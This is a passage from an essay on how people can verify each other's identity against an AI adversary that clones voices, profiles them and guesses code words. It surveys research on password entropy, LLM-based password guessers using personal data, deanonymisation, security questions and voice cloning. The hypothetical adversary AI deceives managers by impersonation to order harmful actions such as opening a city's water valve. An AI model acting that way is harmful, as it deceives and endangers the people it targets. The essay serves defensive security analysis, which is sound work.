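*Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum* (Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason why effort helps so little. Castillo and colleagues think that people trying to be unpredictable use the same mental process as when they estimate probabilities, which moves from one possibility to others nearby. An older theory says that people try to suppress their habits and sometimes fail. In two experiments, people showed the same flaws even when they had to imitate an uneven distribution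 or one they had only just learned. If Castillo and colleagues are right, trying harder to suppress habits would not remove the flaws.

### Seventy million passwords

Passwords are closer to code words, because people choose them once and want to keep them secret. In *The science of guessing* (2012), Joseph Bonneau measured millions of passwords without reading them, with help from the internet company Yahoo. As users logged in, a program hashed their passwords with a secret key, which the experimenters later destroyed. Identical passwords gave identical hashes, so Bonneau could count how many people shared each password. He explains in *The science of password guessing* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2012) that these counts are enough to calculate how well an ideal guesser would do.

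He worked out how many guesses per account an attacker needs to get into a given share of accounts, then found the length of random key that would be equally hard to guess. He didn't use Shannon entropy because too many passwords appear only once for anyone to estimate it from a sample of realistic size.

Passwords gave less than 10 bits of protection against an attacker who can make only a few guesses online. The University of Cambridge reported that about one per cent of passwords were guessed within ten tries. Ten guesses would succeed equally often against a secret chosen at random from 1,000 values, which is almost exactly 10 bits. The most common password must be at least as common as the average of the top ten, so the min-entropy can't be higher than this.

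Bonneau's figure rises to about 20 bits, or roughly a million guesses, against an offline attacker with the best possible dictionary. It is higher because this attacker wants a large share of the accounts and must try many rarer passwords. But a machine that tests 10¹² guesses a second would make a million guesses in about a microsecond.

Passwords were about equally weak in every age group and nationality that Bonneau could identify, and even among users who had registered a payment card and so had something to lose. Using a dictionary made for one particular population never made an attacker more than twice as efficient, a gain of at most one bit. Knowing that Ruth is a middle-aged French speaker is therefore of little use to someone guessing her password, though knowing her personally could help much more.

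### Password guessers that know the target

Older password-cracking tools start from a dictionary and apply rules, such as replacing letters with digits or joining two words. A language model learns from leaked passwords how probable each next character is, given the characters before it. An attacker can use it to produce whole passwords and try the most probable first. PassGPT, an early example, used the design of the language model GPT-2 but was trained only on passwords. *PassGPT+* (2026) took a model already trained on ordinary text, trained it further on passwords, and guessed significantly better. If knowledge of ordinary language helps with passwords, it should help even more with code words, which are usually ordinary words.

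Such a model can also use facts about the target. *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (2025) presents PassLLM, a family of guessers tested on eleven sets of real passwords. One version, given personal data about the user, found the passwords of 12.54% to 31.63% of ordinary users within 100 guesses, depending on the dataset, and did 15% to 46% better than the best earlier method. Other versions use passwords the same person chose for other sites.

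These rates set an upper limit on the min-entropy of the passwords given the personal data. If 100 guesses succeed 31.63% of the time, the best possible first guess must succeed at least 0.3163% of the time, or once in 316, so the min-entropy is at most 8.3 bits. The lowest rate, 12.54%, gives at most 9.6 bits. The true values are probably lower, since a guesser's first attempt is usually better than its hundredth. Subtracting these figures from Bonneau's would not measure the value of the personal data, because the passwords came from different sites.

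Other researchers had much less success. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) gave three small general-purpose models a person's name, username, birth date, hobbies and email address, and asked for likely passwords. The models, which had not been trained on real passwords, guessed poorly. Fluency in language is evidently not enough to guess passwords well. But the largest of the three models had only about a billion parameters, so we can infer little about how well a frontier model would guess from the same facts, and even less about one trained on passwords.

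An attacker also has to find the facts. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) points out that language models could find them on their own, for instance by searching a victim's social media, and then use them to guess passwords. At present, a criminal would seldom spend hours studying one family. If software can do it for a few cents, ordinary families will face attacks that used to be worthwhile only against the rich.

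### Why predicting people is not the same as guessing their secrets

Recent models predict much more about people than their passwords. The best known is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a general language model, on about ten million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Given a description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next choice.

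Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose choices it had not seen in training. They compared it with the original Llama and the specialised models that psychologists had written for particular experiments. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. In many of these experiments, people had only two or a few options.

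Wei Liu and Nai Ding reported in 2025 that Centaur could still predict choices in several tasks after they removed the instructions or replaced them with misleading ones. It may therefore rely on regularities in the choices without using the task description. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a model of how people think, but it gives a coalition little reassurance, because Shannon's machine beat people with only 16 bits of memory and no model of how they think.

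Centaur has only a few minutes of experimental data on each participant. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, was an early attempt to simulate particular people in more depth. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. A language model then read each person's transcript and answered a long social survey as that person. Its answers matched the real person's about 69% of the time.

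When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their answers only about 81% of the time. The headline figure of 85% is the simulations' accuracy divided by that 81%. Simulations given only a person's age, sex, race and political views scored 71% on the same scale, so the interview added about 14 points.

Later results for such "digital twins" have been more modest. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to roughly 500 questions, then compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. The correlation between a person's responses and the twin's averaged only about 0.2. Interviews may give a model more useful information than questionnaires do, but twins also seem able to do well on familiar survey questions and badly on new ones.

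None of these scores converts directly into bits of information about a secret word. If 65% of people give the more common answer to a survey question, a simulation that is right 69% of the time is barely better than always giving that answer. No code word is nearly that common, and Ruth has thousands to choose from. Her survey answers also depend on stable opinions about politics, religion or money, which affect many other things she says but do not determine whether her word is "walrus" or "kettle".

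A model's accuracy at predicting survey answers can also understate its ability to guess a code word. If Ruth has used her dog's name and the dog appears in her photographs, even a model that predicts her survey answers badly will guess the word. That one detail helps the adversary more than predicting a hundred of her attitudes, which may bring it no closer to the word.

A direct test would be to ask a few thousand people to invent code words, give a model everything they are willing to share about themselves, and count how often its first guess is right. The success rate would put an upper limit on the average min-entropy of the words, given those data. This test would be more useful to coalitions than another survey, and not very expensive.

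### The code word that the FBI recommends

The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (December 2024) advises readers to "create a secret word or phrase with your family to verify their identity," but doesn't explain how to choose it. News Anyway reports that the FBI also suggests secret phrases for colleagues on voice and video calls, and quotes a security executive, James Scobey, who wants companies to generate the phrases at random.

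Voice-cloning fraud prompted this advice. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, describes how Deborah Del Mastro of California heard what sounded like her daughter crying for help. A man told her that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico, but her daughter was at work the whole time.

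A reasonable guess is that an invented family word has 7 to 10 bits against such a caller who is a stranger to the family, so the caller's best first guess would succeed between one time in 128 and one time in about 1,000. The nearest guide is passwords, which have at most about 10 bits. Families may choose a single important word more carefully than another website password, but they also want one that a child or grandparent can remember and say, which favours pets, foods, places and family jokes.

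This is enough to stop most fraudsters. A caller who tried the most popular word on 10,000 families would succeed with between 10 and 78 of them, so the risk to any one family would be small. In practice he would probably make an excuse instead of guessing, saying that the daughter was too frightened to think or that there was no time. The word helps only if the family has agreed to accept no excuses. Scobey likewise advises companies to make the check "automatic and no-exception".

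The FBI also advises people to hang up, look up the number of the organisation that supposedly called, and ring it themselves. This would have saved Del Mastro, because she could have reached her daughter at work. Calling back works against an ordinary fraudster, who controls only his own call, but the managers' adversary controls the line and can answer in Ruth's voice when Daniel rings her back.

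The word is also much weaker against this adversary, especially if the adversary has seen other words that Ruth invented. I estimate an invented word at 3 to 6 bits, so the first guess succeeds between one time in eight and one time in 64. No experiment directly supports this range. It is lower than the limit of 8.3 to 9.6 bits from PassLLM because the adversary knows far more than a name and a birth date, and because a memorable spoken word can vary less than a password. The estimate could be several bits too low if Ruth chose a word unrelated to anything she has ever said or done, and it is too high if she chose her dog's name.

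Even at 6 bits, one false order in 64 would get through on the first attempt. A family might accept this risk for a call about money, since it can limit how much it sends, but managers who can cut off a city's water should not. If all twenty share a word, the adversary also gets up to sixty guesses, and PassLLM found up to a third of the passwords in a dataset with only 100.

### Choosing something deliberately odd

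A manager could pick an absurd code word, such as "flugelhorn", instead of her dog's name. A word with no link to the adversary's data about her removes the easiest way to guess it. Some people can also produce a nearly random string of bits, as shown by the handful whom Bocharov and colleagues could not predict at all.

Avoiding obvious patterns also reduces unpredictability only slightly. People who invent random digits, for example, rarely repeat a digit immediately. If Ruth rules out every six-digit number with two equal digits side by side but chooses among the rest at random, 590,490 of the million numbers remain, a loss of about 0.8 bits.

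Ruth probably won't choose among the rest at random. People looking for an odd word think of words that feel odd to them, and the same words are likely to feel odd to others. Suppose Ruth knows 30,000 words, and there is an even chance that she will choose one of a hundred that people find funny. The adversary's best guess then succeeds at least one time in 200, which leaves at most 7.6 bits, whereas a random choice from all 30,000 would give her almost 15. If the adversary also knows her sense of humour, it can shorten the list. "Flugelhorn" would be even easier to guess if she once played in a brass band and has forgotten that she mentioned it.

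The digit experiments support this suspicion. The people in Kiel were trying to avoid patterns, and how they did so helped identify them. Schulz and colleagues found that people differ in the patterns they suppress as well as in those they prefer, so the adversary can learn a person's deliberate oddness along with their other habits.

Ruth might be one of the few unpredictable people, but a program's failure to predict her would not prove it. The studies also measured unpredictability over long series of digits or bits, and someone who does well at that may still favour a certain kind of word.

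Other people may help someone to be slightly less predictable. Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026), in *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*, studied nine people who played rock-paper-scissors in matches of 300 rounds. A series of moves scored higher if it contained fewer repeated patterns. Nobody scored above 84 against a computer that chose at random, but a few did when people played against each other. An opponent who exploits a habit may force a player to give it up. Nine players are too few to settle the matter, and it is not clear that inventing a word with a colleague would have the same effect. Two managers who invent one together may just choose a joke they share, and the adversary may know it.

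Kim and colleagues remark that people who wanted randomness have long used dice, coins and cards, perhaps because they sensed that their own ability to produce it was limited. If Ruth wants an odd word, she can roll dice to choose a page and a line in a dictionary.

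## Shared memories, voices and other personal knowledge

Few people have a randomly generated secret ready, so when a call sounds suspicious, most rely on the voice or ask the caller something only the real person should know.

### The question about a book at Ferrari

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from Benedetto Vigna, the company's chief executive. The number was unfamiliar, and the messages asked for help with a big, secret acquisition. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) describes the phone call that followed. The caller spoke with Vigna's southern Italian accent and wanted to discuss a currency transaction, but the executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice. He said he needed to identify the caller and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended to him a few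 days earlier. The caller hung up.

The fraudster could have put together the voice, photograph and plausible story from public material, but the book recommendation came from a private exchange. The executive also thought of the question on the spot, so the fraudster couldn't prepare for it as he might have for a question about a birthday. But the fraudster gave up easily, and the executive might have let it pass if he had said that he recommends books to everyone and had no time for games.

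An adversary with the two men's messages would have done better. If Vigna had typed the title, or the executive had thanked him for it in writing, the answer would have had 0 bits of min-entropy. If Vigna had recommended the book aloud, away from any device, the adversary could still have searched his orders, his photographs and his messages to other people, since someone enthusiastic about a book usually recommends it more than once. If this had left ten equally likely titles, the answer would have had 3.3 bits. Ten is a guess, but the title would be as hard to guess as a random six-digit number only if there were a million equally likely titles, 100,000 times as many.

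The adversary might have been able to learn the book's title by telephoning Vigna in the executive's voice and asking him for it. People often forget titles, so the question would arouse less suspicion than a request for line 47 of a key sheet.

### Questions that websites ask

Websites have long used personal questions to let people back into their accounts, so researchers know a good deal about how easily others can answer them. Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009), in *It's no secret*, tested the questions of the four most popular webmail providers. They asked participants to answer the questions, then asked people who knew the participants to guess the answers. The study involved 130 people, according to *Are Your "Secret Questions" Too Easily Answered?*

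Acquaintances whom the participants would not have trusted with a password guessed 17% of the answers. Even if each acquaintance had five tries, the answers would provide at most 4.9 bits of security on average. CIO's *Study* reports that partners whom the participants did trust guessed 28% of the answers to Hotmail's questions. Without knowing the person, the researchers could guess 13% of the answers within five attempts by trying those most popular with other participants, though they attributed this partly to many participants living in the same area. Questions that people wrote for themselves were no better, since a stranger could answer 15% of them within five attempts.

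*Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) used a far larger dataset from Google to study the answers users had registered and how well they remembered them. The dataset covered hundreds of millions of questions and answers and millions of account recovery attempts (Bursztein and Caron, 2015, *New Research*). A single guess, "pizza", matched the favourite food of 19.7% of English-speaking users, which leaves at most 2.3 bits. Ten guesses could find the birthplace of 39% of Korean-speaking users. Some users had given false answers to make guessing harder, but their choices were so predictable that the answers became easier to guess overall.

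Users also forgot their answers. In the United States, 40% of English-speaking users couldn't give the right answer when they needed it. Recall was 76% for a father's middle name but only 9% for a frequent flyer number. Bonneau and colleagues concluded that it seems "next to impossible" to find questions that are both secure and memorable.

Asking two security questions instead of one makes an account harder to break into, but users are less likely to remember both answers. With ten guesses, an attacker had a 6.9% chance of finding a user's city of birth and a 14.6% chance of finding the father's middle name, but only a 1% chance of finding both. Users could recall both answers 59% of the time.

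The attackers in the Google study knew little more about a user than the user's language. It should help that coalition members can ask each other about experiences that no form would ask about, but their adversary can look up information about them. In 2008, a student got into the Yahoo account of Sarah Palin, then a candidate for vice president, by researching the answers to her security questions. CIO reports that he said it took less than an hour.

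### What language models infer from ordinary writing

The student needed answers that someone had published, but a language model can also infer facts that nobody stated. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" at an intersection. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

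Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They read the profiles themselves and recorded what they could tell about eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth, then gave the comments to nine models. GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. After commercial software removed every place name it could find, GPT-4 still identified the writer's location about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

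GPT-4 correctly inferred place of birth, a common security question, in 92.7% of cases. But the human readers could suggest a birthplace for only 50 of the 520 people, so the figure applies to those whose comments revealed it. The design also can't show whether a model can infer things that careful human readers miss, because the readers supplied the correct answers.

A chatbot can also ask for missing facts. In a simulation, Staab and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4 to chat pleasantly while steering the conversation towards the other party's home, age and sex. Other copies played users and were told not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed correctly 59.2% of the time. If Ruth enjoys talking to an assistant that works for the adversary, the adversary could learn personal facts about her without hacking her phone.

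More recent systems search the web for themselves. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built one that starts with little more than a name and an employer or university. It assembled a profile in under ten minutes, for less than $3. More than 90% of the facts it reported were correct, though that figure doesn't measure how much it missed. Chen and colleagues worry most about facts that appear in no single source. In their example, a student posts a conference acceptance with her name blacked out, and elsewhere praises the food near her campus. The second post reveals her city, which has only one university, and her name can then be found in the conference's public list of papers.

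Writing under a false name gives less protection than it used to. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked AI agents to identify them. The agents named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 each, and did not name the rest. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who try to stay anonymous would be harder to find. They also think the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, at much lower cost. If Ruth once told a funny story about Daniel on a forum under an invented name, she should assume that the adversary has read it and knows who they both are.

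### Recorded, inferable and arbitrary memories

A shared memory's value as a secret depends on how the adversary might learn it. A recorded memory is one that left a trace the adversary can read, such as a message, a photograph, a card payment or a story retold near a phone. It provides 0 bits of secrecy, however private it feels.

An inferable memory has left no direct trace, but other facts make some answers much more likely. Suppose Ruth asks Daniel where they ate after last year's conference. Nobody wrote it down, but only three restaurants near the hall were open at that hour, and Daniel doesn't eat fish. The lake where a manager learned to sail is also inferable.

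The third kind is unrecorded and arbitrary, in that nothing on record about the two people or their circumstances favours one answer over another. Suppose Ruth and Daniel left their phones in the car and walked to a hut with eight numbered hooks by the door, and Daniel hung his coat on number 6. If he had no reason to prefer any hook, the number has 3 bits of entropy, the same as a key drawn at random from eight values, even against an AI with a perfect model of his usual behaviour.

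People tend to forget arbitrary details and remember striking events, such as a dog running off with their lunch. If the question is "What did the dog steal?", an adversary will try "a sandwich" first. People also retell such stories, usually near a phone that could record them. Bonneau and colleagues found the same conflict in security questions, where users forgot the answers that were hardest to guess.

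### Why a pair soon runs out of arbitrary memories

An impostor can guess a 3-bit memory one time in eight, so Ruth and Daniel would need seven independent memories, or 21 bits, to be slightly more secure than with a random six-digit number. If they can think of thirty after ten years of working together, they have enough for four checks. Other pairs among the twenty managers have met only twice, in a conference room full of laptops, so they have no memories they can use, and the coalition can't quickly create them.

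Like a spoken code word, each answer can be used only once. Even asking the question reveals that there was a hut and that the hooks had numbers. Password-authenticated key exchange could compare the answers without exposing them, but only if both people use computers they trust and type exactly the same thing, so "sandwich" and "ham sandwich" would not match.

Honest people also remember things differently, and a shared memory works only if two people agree on it. In the study by Schechter and colleagues, participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months. Answers can change too. According to PLANADVISER's *Secret Questions Can Be Easy to Break*, Google users gave their registered favourite food correctly 74% of the time after a month, 53% after three months and 47% after a year.

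Suppose Ruth and Daniel agree on each of their seven memories with probability 0.8. If every answer must match, the real Ruth passes only 21% of the time. If Daniel accepts five matches out of seven, she passes 85% of the time, but an impostor who guesses at random among eight possible answers to each question passes one time in 1,944. Allowing two mistakes reduces the protection from 21 bits to less than 11.

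Finally, neither of them can be sure that their memories were never recorded. Daniel may have had a second phone in his rucksack, or told his wife about the walk in a message. The risks are also linked, because a single device could have captured every memory from the same weekend. As with the slip of paper that a camera may have recorded, a 1% chance of this limits all seven memories together to 6.6 bits. A camera can capture a random key too, but the members know when they are making a key and can empty the room first, whereas they made their memories years earlier, when they had no reason to be careful.

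### Voices, faces and writing styles

Ruth's colleagues also recognise her by her voice, her face and the way she writes. These identify her because few other people share them, but they aren't secrets, since she reveals them to everyone she talks or writes to, and she can't replace them. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, her colleagues have to assume that the enemy knows them.

A voice was good evidence because it was easy to recognise and hard to copy. This kind of security lasts only while copying stays hard. Once copying becomes easy, it fails for everyone at once. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists a free voice-cloning program that needs between half a minute and two minutes of someone's speech and about ten minutes of training. A face on a video call has the same problem. A face seen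 in person is still strong evidence, because the adversary can't send a physical copy of someone to a meeting.

Writing style also identifies people. Lermen and colleagues' system extracts style, among other features, from posts, and one of their examples is a person who never capitalises sentences. A model that detects this habit can also imitate it.

### How well people and machines detect cloned voices

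Listeners are poor at telling cloned voices from real ones. Xavier (2025), in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, cites an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which people thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Notebookcheck reports similar results from a newer study, in which listeners were right 61.3% to 65.9% of the time for commercial and language-model-based systems and 75.4% to 76.8% for older, simpler methods. People in that study had become more likely to doubt real voices, though they were no worse at detecting synthetic speech.

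This matters because a listener who calls everything fake will catch every clone. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026), each participant heard or read one short scam attempt. According to a summary of the study, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, listeners correctly identified 70.3% of the AI voices but only 24.3% to 45.8% of the human ones. So they judged AI voices to be human 29.7% of the time, and in some conditions they judged human voices to be human less often than that. If Daniel began 50% confident that a caller was human, and listened as well as these people did at their best, deciding that the voice sounded human should raise his confidence to only 61%.

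Cloned voices can fool software too. Hong and colleagues cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. They then played the clones to a speaker-verification system set to accept the wrong human only once in 10,000 attempts. It accepted between 43.1% and 82.7% of the clones, depending on the cloning program. The system checks whether two recordings share the features of one voice, and a good clone has those features.

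A second kind of software looks for signs that speech is synthetic. The best detector that Hong and colleagues tested had an error rate of 0.83% on clones made by the programs it had trained on. When they added speech from eight unfamiliar systems, the rate rose about thirtyfold, to 24.84%, though the exact figure is uncertain because that test used only 326 recordings. Background noise raised the error rate to 16.24%, but training on noisy recordings reduced it to 2.55%.

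Better detectors will probably follow, and they may stop a fraudster who uses last year's program. But the managers' adversary can get any detector the managers can buy and privately test cloned voices against it until one passes, much as an attacker guesses passwords offline.

### Why a convincing request may matter more than the voice

Heiding and colleagues also asked whether people would do what the caller wanted. They gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript from one of five scams, such as a bank's security call or a sister in distress. Across all five, 16.5% said they would comply or were unsure. The figure was 36.1% for the sister scam with a cloned voice.

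Participants only said what they would do, and the total includes those who were unsure. Nobody lost money, and the sister wasn't the participant's own. In a real call, some of the people counted in the total would become suspicious and hang up. Some who said no might give in to a voice they love, particularly if the caller could answer their objections, which a recording can't do. The study is better evidence about which calls work than about how many people would fall for one.

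Heiding and colleagues found that how persuasive the caller seemed predicted participants' willingness to comply better than anything else they measured, whether participants thought the caller was a human or an AI. Training managers to recognize artificial speech would therefore leave much of the danger in place. A manager who has decided to act only on a correct tag can still refuse a caller they find completely persuasive.

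Heiding and colleagues estimate that a scammer who pays American wages loses about $27 an hour. For three of the AI voice systems, they estimate a profit of $1 to $3 an hour before development costs. By lowering costs, automation could spread voice fraud to ordinary families, just as it could spread password guessing.

### Whether a close friend would notice

Some people will reply that these experiments used strangers and short recordings, whereas Daniel has known Ruth for twenty years. In a half-hour conversation, he would notice a joke she wouldn't make, a silence in the wrong place, or too much patience with a subject that bores her. An impostor would have to get all of this right at once.

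A long conversation can combine many weak clues into strong evidence of who is speaking. Suppose an impostor posing as Ruth makes an odd remark 5% of the time, while the real Ruth, who is sometimes tired or distracted, makes one 1% of the time. If Daniel hears 60 remarks and allows up to two odd ones, he will wrongly suspect Ruth about 2% of the time, but the impostor will pass about 42% of the time. If he hears 240 remarks and allows up to six odd ones, he will wrongly suspect Ruth about 1% of the time, and the impostor will pass only about 4% of the time.

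All of this depends on the gap between 5% and 1%. If the adversary imitates Ruth well enough to seem odd no more often than she does, Daniel can't tell them apart, however long he talks. Today's simulations of particular people are probably not that good, since digital twins did badly at predicting their originals' responses in new studies. But the adversary can adjust to Daniel's reactions and blame a mistake on lack of sleep. It can also call about an emergency, when half an hour of reminiscence would be absurd.

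The AI may need to imitate Ruth for only one sentence. It can connect her to Daniel, let them talk for half an hour, and then take over her voice to order him to open the main valve. Even if Daniel correctly recognizes Ruth from their conversation, he can't conclude that she gave the order.

Known frauds offer little guidance. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*, the Ferrari executive noticed inconsistencies in the voice's tone during a follow-up call. But Xavier describes a 2019 case in which criminals imitated a German chief executive's voice and persuaded a subordinate at a British subsidiary to send them €220,000. Both targets knew the man being imitated, but neither case involved a long conversation between close friends, and impersonations that are never detected go unreported.

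An experiment could give better evidence of whether people can tell an old friend from a model. Researchers could recruit pairs of old friends who agree to hand over years of messages and recordings, train a model on this material, and arrange calls of different lengths. The caller would sometimes be the real friend, including on bad days, and sometimes the model, and in some calls the model would take over from the friend halfway through. The person answering would win money for judging correctly and wouldn't know how many calls involved the model. The researchers would have to report both how often people rejected their real friends and how often they accepted the model.

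Until then, Daniel can reasonably refuse an order because something feels wrong, but the lack of such a feeling is not a good reason to obey one. Even if nobody were fooled, the researchers would need about 3,000 false calls to be 95% confident that an impostor succeeds less than once in a thousand calls, and they would have to repeat the test with each better model.

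## Random secrets kept in memory or on paper

If Ruth picks a secret by rolling dice, no model of her can predict it. Keeping the secret is harder, because she has to either memorise something that means nothing to her or carry it on paper that someone else could read.

### Words picked by dice

The public list has 7,776 words, one for each of the 6⁵ ways that five dice can fall. Ruth reads the dice from left to right, say 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, and looks up word 41625, which gives her 12.9 bits. She must not sort the dice first, because putting them in ascending order leaves only 252 possible results, and each of the most likely ones comes up about one time in 65.

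The number of words Ruth needs depends on how the adversary can test its guesses. With three spoken guesses, it finds a single word about one time in 2,600. If all twenty managers share the word, it gets sixty guesses, and its chance rises to about 1 in 130. Two words make about 60 million possible pairs, so sixty guesses succeed about one time in a million, which is low enough for a spoken check. But whatever Ruth says aloud is no longer secret, so a six-word phrase lasts for three checks if she uses two words at a time, and only one if she recites it all.

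Suppose Ruth's computer turns the phrase into a key that locks a file, and the adversary gets a copy of the file. The adversary can then guess offline, as fast as its computers allow. Six words have 77.5 bits of entropy, so a machine that tests 10¹² phrases a second would need about 7,000 years to try them all, but one that tests 10¹⁸ a second would finish in under three days. Ten words would take the faster machine about 26 trillion years. A quantum search for the ten words would finish in half a minute if it could run at the same speed, and Ruth would need twenty words to restore the margin. No length is enough if the adversary's computing power is unlimited. The managers should therefore keep dice words for spoken checks, where Daniel can refuse further guesses.

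### How well people memorise random codes

Computer security once relied on assigned passwords. In 1985, American defence guidelines required machines to generate all of them, but researchers soon found many users writing them down, and by the 1990s most organisations let people choose their own. Bonneau and Schechter (2014) recount this history in *Towards reliable storage of 56-bit secrets in human memory* and suggest that the training was at fault, because users saw a random password once and had to remember it permanently.

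Their alternative was spaced repetition, in which people meet the same information many times with gaps in between. They recruited people online for what looked like a study of attention and paid them to play a one-minute game 90 times within 15 days. At each login, participants entered a password of their own and then a short random code. The website displayed the code after a delay that grew by a third of a second each time, up to ten seconds, so anyone who had learned the code could save time by typing it from memory. Once a participant had done so three times in a row, the website added another piece to the code. The full code was either twelve letters or six words from a list of 676, which both come to 56.4 bits.

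Of the 133 people who had a code and finished the study, 126 typed all of it from memory at some point, after a median of 36 logins. Learning it took them less than twelve minutes in total. When Bonneau and Schechter asked for the code at least three days later, 98 of 112 people, or 88%, remembered it exactly. After roughly two more weeks without practice, 61 of 104, or 59%, still remembered it. Participants remembered codes made of words slightly better than codes made of letters, though the difference could be chance. About a fifth of participants said they had stored the code somewhere, but they recalled it no better than the others.

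These people may have been more patient than most, since 21 of those who had to learn a code quit after two or three games and nobody in the comparison group, which had no codes, did. But people also forget passwords they choose themselves. Bonneau and Schechter cite a 1990 experiment by Zviran and Haga in which, after three months, fewer than half of the participants could recall the password they had chosen, and recall was no worse for assigned random passwords.

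If the twenty managers did as well as these participants, about twelve would still know their codes after two weeks without using them. A real emergency might not come for two years, so the managers would have to keep rehearsing. Rehearsal is easy for someone who logs in to a website nine times a day, but the managers must do it away from their devices, perhaps by writing the code out once a week, checking it against a sealed copy and burning the paper.

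In *Testing Computer-Aided Mnemonics and Feedback for Fast Memorization of High-Value Secrets*, Das, Hong and Schechter (2016) looked for ways to learn such codes faster and remember them longer. They tried stories, live feedback during practice, and peg-words, which link each item to a word in a sequence the learner already knows. To their surprise, peg-words and feedback helped little. A story doesn't make random words easier to guess, because Ruth picks the words with dice before she thinks of the story. They become easier to guess only if she rerolls until the words suggest a good story.

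A 56-bit code is far longer than a spoken check needs, but a machine making 10¹² guesses a second could try every code in about a day. Bonneau and Schechter assumed that a computer would slow each guess by requiring a calculation. A two-second calculation on an ordinary processor adds the equivalent of about 24 bits, but a machine making 10¹⁸ simple trials a second could still try every code in less than three weeks.

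People still have a good reason to make the effort to learn random codes. As Schechter and Bonneau put it in the slides for their talk, nobody can prove that a secret is hard to guess if its user chose it.

### Secrets that the holder cannot state

People can also learn a random secret without knowing what it is, much as they can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how. In *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* (2012), Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues used this implicit learning to store a key that its holder could not reveal even under threat.

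Players played a computer game in which circles fell down six columns, and pressed the matching key as each circle reached the bottom. The game adjusted its speed so that players hit about 70% of the circles. Most of the circles followed a hidden sequence of 30 keystrokes, which the game repeated with random stretches in between. Each ordered pair of different keys occurred exactly once in the sequence, so there were no especially frequent keys or pairs to notice. About 248 billion sequences meet this condition, which gives the secret 37.8 bits. Training took 30 to 45 minutes and covered 3,780 circles.

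To prove who she is, the player later plays the game for five or six minutes. The game mixes her sequence with two random ones, and she passes if she does clearly better on hers. Straight after training, players hit 79.2% of the circles in their own sequence and 70.6% in the others. They rated their own sequence only slightly more familiar, at 6.5 out of 10 compared with 5.15 for the others. Bojinov and colleagues also tried to extract the sequence by having players respond to every possible run of three keys equally often. The players were not reliably better at the runs from their own sequence.

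The average advantage survived delays of one and two weeks, but the test often failed to identify individuals. It detected the trained sequence in 25 of 35 players immediately after training, in 15 of 32 after a week, and in 49 of 80 after two weeks, when the test was twice as long. At the test's statistical threshold, an untrained player would also pass by luck up to about one time in twenty. So although the sequence has almost 38 bits, a single such test gives at most about 4 bits of protection against an impostor who plays normally. An impostor who deliberately plays badly on two of the three sequences has a one in three chance of favouring the right one. Bojinov and colleagues propose teaching each person four sequences and mixing them with eight others, which reduces that chance to about 1 in 500.

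The method is of little use on the telephone, because the examiner must make sure that a living person is playing without electronic help. Anyone who records a few successful tests can also work out the sequence. The computer that runs the test has to store the sequence, so an adversary that has broken into that computer can get it without the player. The test might add some security at the door of a meeting if the managers had a machine they trusted, but there they can already see one another's faces.

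### Answering challenges in the head

Ruth could use the same memorised secret for many calls if she never said it and instead used it to work out a different answer to each question. In *Secure Human Identification Protocols*, Hopper and Blum (2001) looked for a way that travellers could do this in their heads if they had lost their luggage and could not trust any computer at hand.

In their simplest scheme, the secret is a set of positions. Suppose Ruth and Daniel have drawn positions 2, 5 and 9. Daniel reads out ten random digits:

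4 7 1 0 8 3 3 6 5 2

Ruth adds the digits in her three positions, 7 + 8 + 5 = 20, and gives the last digit of the sum, 0. Someone listening hears the question and the answer but not which digits she added. However, there are only 120 ways to choose three positions out of ten, and each answer rules out about nine in ten of the wrong choices, so three answers usually reveal the secret.

Longer challenges make it impractical to try every set of positions, but each answer is still a simple equation. With 200-digit challenges, an ordinary computer could solve for the positions after about 200 answers. Hopper and Blum therefore have Ruth give a random answer, say, one time in seven. The wrong answers make some of the equations false, and nobody knows a fast way to solve such a system when the challenges are very long.

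Ruth would have to roll dice to decide when to answer wrongly, because people are bad at making mistakes at random. The adversary can also call her in Daniel's voice and repeat one challenge several times. Her most frequent answer will be the right one, so the adversary can again solve the equations for her secret.

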